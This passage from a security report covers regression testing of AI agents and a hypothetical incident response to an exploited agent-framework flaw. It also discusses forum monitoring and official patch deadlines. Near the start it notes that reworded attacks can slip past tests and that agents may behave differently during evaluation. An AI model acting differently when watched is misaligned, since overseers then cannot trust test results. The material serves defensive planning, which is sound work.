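Passing the regression test shows only that the system resisted those attacks under those conditions. The system may still fail against a reworded version of the same attack. The test doesn't cover long conversations unless someone has included them, and it won't find a missing login check in the software around the model. The joint guidance warns that small changes in wording can alter the results of agent tests, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

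An old test set can also become too easy. As attackers move from copied prompts to agents' settings files, a company that kept testing only the prompts would see its results improve but miss the newer method. Testers should regularly add new attacks and protect the set, because it may contain methods that still work elsewhere.

### An exploited flaw on a Friday evening

A hypothetical company sells furniture online. Its AI customer-service agent reads emails, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to €50. The agent's server is open to the internet and holds an API key and a database password.

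At 15:00 on Friday, the makers of the agent framework publish an advisory about a flaw that lets outsiders run their own code on the server. Attackers are already using it, and no fix exists yet. The company's alert service passes on the warning at 18:40.

| Time | Decision | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:40 | Check the inventory, which shows that the server is affected and open to the internet | On-call engineer |
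| 19:05 | Turn off the agent, send emails to a staff queue and disconnect the server, but leave it running | On-call engineer, without asking anyone |
| 19:20 | Copy the server's memory, disk and logs | On-call engineer |
| 20:10 | Cancel the API key and database password | Security lead |
| 20:30 | Look for signs of a break-in, including before 15:00 | Security lead |
| 21:30 | Decide whether the company has to report anything | Company lawyer |
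| Saturday 11:00 | Start testing the fix, which the framework's makers have just released | Engineering lead |
| 15:30 | Put a newly built server with the fix in place and run the regression test | Engineering lead |
| 16:30 | Restart the agent without refunds | Head of customer service, with the security lead's agreement |
| Monday 10:00 | Allow refunds again | Head of customer service, with the security lead's agreement |

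The engineer must be able to turn the agent off at 19:05 without first finding a manager. A false alarm will leave some customers waiting until morning for an answer, but searching for a manager on a Friday night may give an attacker several more hours. Turning the agent back on can wait until two people agree.

The security lead cancels the credentials even if there is no sign of a break-in, because disconnecting the server won't stop a thief who has already copied them. The engineers build a new server because a fix closes the way in but doesn't remove an intruder already inside. If the team finds a break-in, it should postpone the restart and check every system that the stolen credentials give access to.

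Afterwards, the company should record three times:

| Measure | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to learn | Friday 15:00, advisory published | 18:40, alert received | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Time to contain | 18:40, alert received | 20:10, last credential cancelled | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Time to fix | 18:40, alert received | Saturday 15:30, repaired server in place | 20 hours 50 minutes |

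The time to fix includes 16 hours and 20 minutes of waiting for the framework's makers. The company should record its own four and a half hours of work separately, so managers don't blame staff for a delay they couldn't control. Following the project's own advisory page might have reduced the time to learn.

The server was open to attack for 4 hours and 5 minutes after the advisory. If nobody had been on call until 9:00 on Monday, it would have been open for at least 66 hours. Both figures exclude the time before the advisory, when attacks could also have happened, so the search for a break-in has to start earlier.

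### What forum monitoring can warn of

The attackers who targeted Langflow and LMDeploy probably worked from public advisories, so watching criminal forums might not have given the furniture company an earlier warning. The advisories are free and also list the versions a company would need to look for.

Monitoring is more useful when a post mentions something the company can check, such as part of one of its keys or a login to its network. The company can then cancel the credential without deciding whether the seller is honest. Posts can also reveal a change in what criminals want, as the advert for MONST3R-AI did by giving stolen keys a new use. That is a reason to tighten spending limits, even if the seller exaggerates.

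Forum monitoring also misses attackers who don't post. In January 2026 Check Point Research described VoidLink, a Linux malware framework that its researchers first took for the work of a team. Working files that the developer accidentally exposed, rather than forum monitoring, later led them to conclude that he had built it alone with a commercial AI programming tool.

False alarms are common because sellers repeat adverts, offer old prompts and lie about what they have. Suppose a service sends 60 alerts a month, each takes half an hour to check, and three lead to useful action. The company then pays for the subscription and its staff spend 30 hours a month checking alerts, or ten hours for each useful one. A company can collect its own numbers during a trial, and should also record whether each useful alert arrived before the same information appeared for free. A small company without anyone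 to check the alerts will usually get more from spending limits and automatic updates.

Buying a sample brings legal risks, which differ between countries. A payment can break sanctions law, and testing another person's stolen key may count as unauthorised access. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to possess in most countries whatever the buyer's purpose. The company should ask a lawyer before contacting a seller, and leaving the purchase to the police or a specialist firm will often be safer. The seller may also deliver nothing. A company that thinks one of its own keys is on sale doesn't need to buy it, because it can cancel every key that might have been stolen.

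### Official guidance and deadlines

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, sets the strictest patch deadlines in recent official guidance. The directive binds US federal civilian agencies, with exceptions for national security systems, and agencies must begin following the deadlines by 7 December 2026. CISA issued it partly because attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack.

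The deadline depends on whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited flaws, whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control they gain. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations:

| Open to the internet? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Flaw on CISA's list | Flaw not on the list |
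|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
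| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

A flaw like Langflow's would get a three-day deadline even before CISA listed it, if attackers could automate the whole attack. That would be much better than waiting for the listing, but still too slow to stop the first attackers. The system also relies on CVE numbers, which may appear only after attacks have begun, as happened with LiteLLM.

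Companies can use the same method, though they aren't bound by it. CISA publishes its answers to three of the four questions for every CVE number, so a company only has to work out whether outsiders can reach its system. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a rule that applies to every organisation. It also notes that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, the problem the furniture company had on Friday night.

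Some companies will have to follow similar rules to keep government customers. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, announced in June that its version would become mandatory on 7 December 2026. Providers that don't comply after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification. Under the rules, providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary.

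The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose advice has no legal force of its own, warned on 1 May 2026 of a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI helps people find more flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* says the NCSC advises patching systems at the edge of the network first and then working inwards. The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* says an earlier edition of the NCSC's guidance suggested updating internet-facing software within five days and operating systems and applications within a week. The NCSC published version 2.1 on the same day as its warning, according to SQ Magazine, so companies should check those deadlines against the new text.

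The six agencies' guidance on agents, also from 1 May, is advisory too, and recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. The furniture company's agent already goes beyond that, because it can read customers' orders and pay out money. NIST's guidance on AI is also voluntary for companies. Its 2025 catalogue is more useful for choosing what to test than for deciding how fast to patch.

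Since 11 September 2026, EU law has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their digital products, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. The law's full technical requirements take effect in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

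The furniture company runs its agent only for itself, so this duty probably doesn't apply to it. A company that sold a customer-service product containing the same framework might have to send its first warning by 18:40 on Saturday. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says that a customer's complaint or a news report can also trigger the deadline, so the time allowed could start running while a message sits unread in a support inbox. If intruders copied customers' personal data, EU privacy law sets a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting most such breaches to the regulator.

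### Faster patching against faulty patches

Attacks can begin within a day of an advisory, which is a strong reason to install fixes quickly, but updates can also do damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A new version may also fail to remove the flaw, as happened with PraisonAI.

Suppose one fix in 50 breaks a service, each failure costs $20,000, and a week of testing would catch every such fault. Testing then saves $400 per fix on average. If a break-in would cost $500,000, the week's delay is worth it only if it adds less than 0.08 percentage points to the chance of one. The added risk is probably well above that for an internet-facing server with a flaw that attackers already use, but may be well below it for an internal system with a flaw that nobody exploits. Google has seen attackers use very few of this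 year's flaws.

Staff can't fix every flaw quickly. Paubox, a security vendor, reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days. Tenable, another vendor, attributes the percentages to Verizon's 2026 breach report. CISA's approach is meant to save work by letting less dangerous flaws wait. At one large federal agency that CISA analysed, about 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. A company with more systems open to the internet would probably have more urgent work.

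Reducing the number of those systems also gains time. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, argues for this in Risky Business' *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, because patching faster helps only up to a point. Under CISA's deadlines, taking a system off the internet can extend the time allowed to fix an unlisted flaw from three days to 60. It doesn't extend the deadline for a listed flaw if attackers can automate the attack and gain total control from it.

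The Stack reports that the NCSC also advises testing updates and considering a phased rollout, in which a company updates a few machines first and the rest once those work. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* adds that the NCSC makes exceptions to automatic updating for safety-critical systems. A phased rollout leaves the remaining machines vulnerable until they are updated, so it works best when staff can disconnect them or turn off the affected feature. The furniture company could spend four and a half hours testing and installing its fix because the agent was already off. Otherwise, it would have had to install the fix untested or leave the server open to attack during testing.
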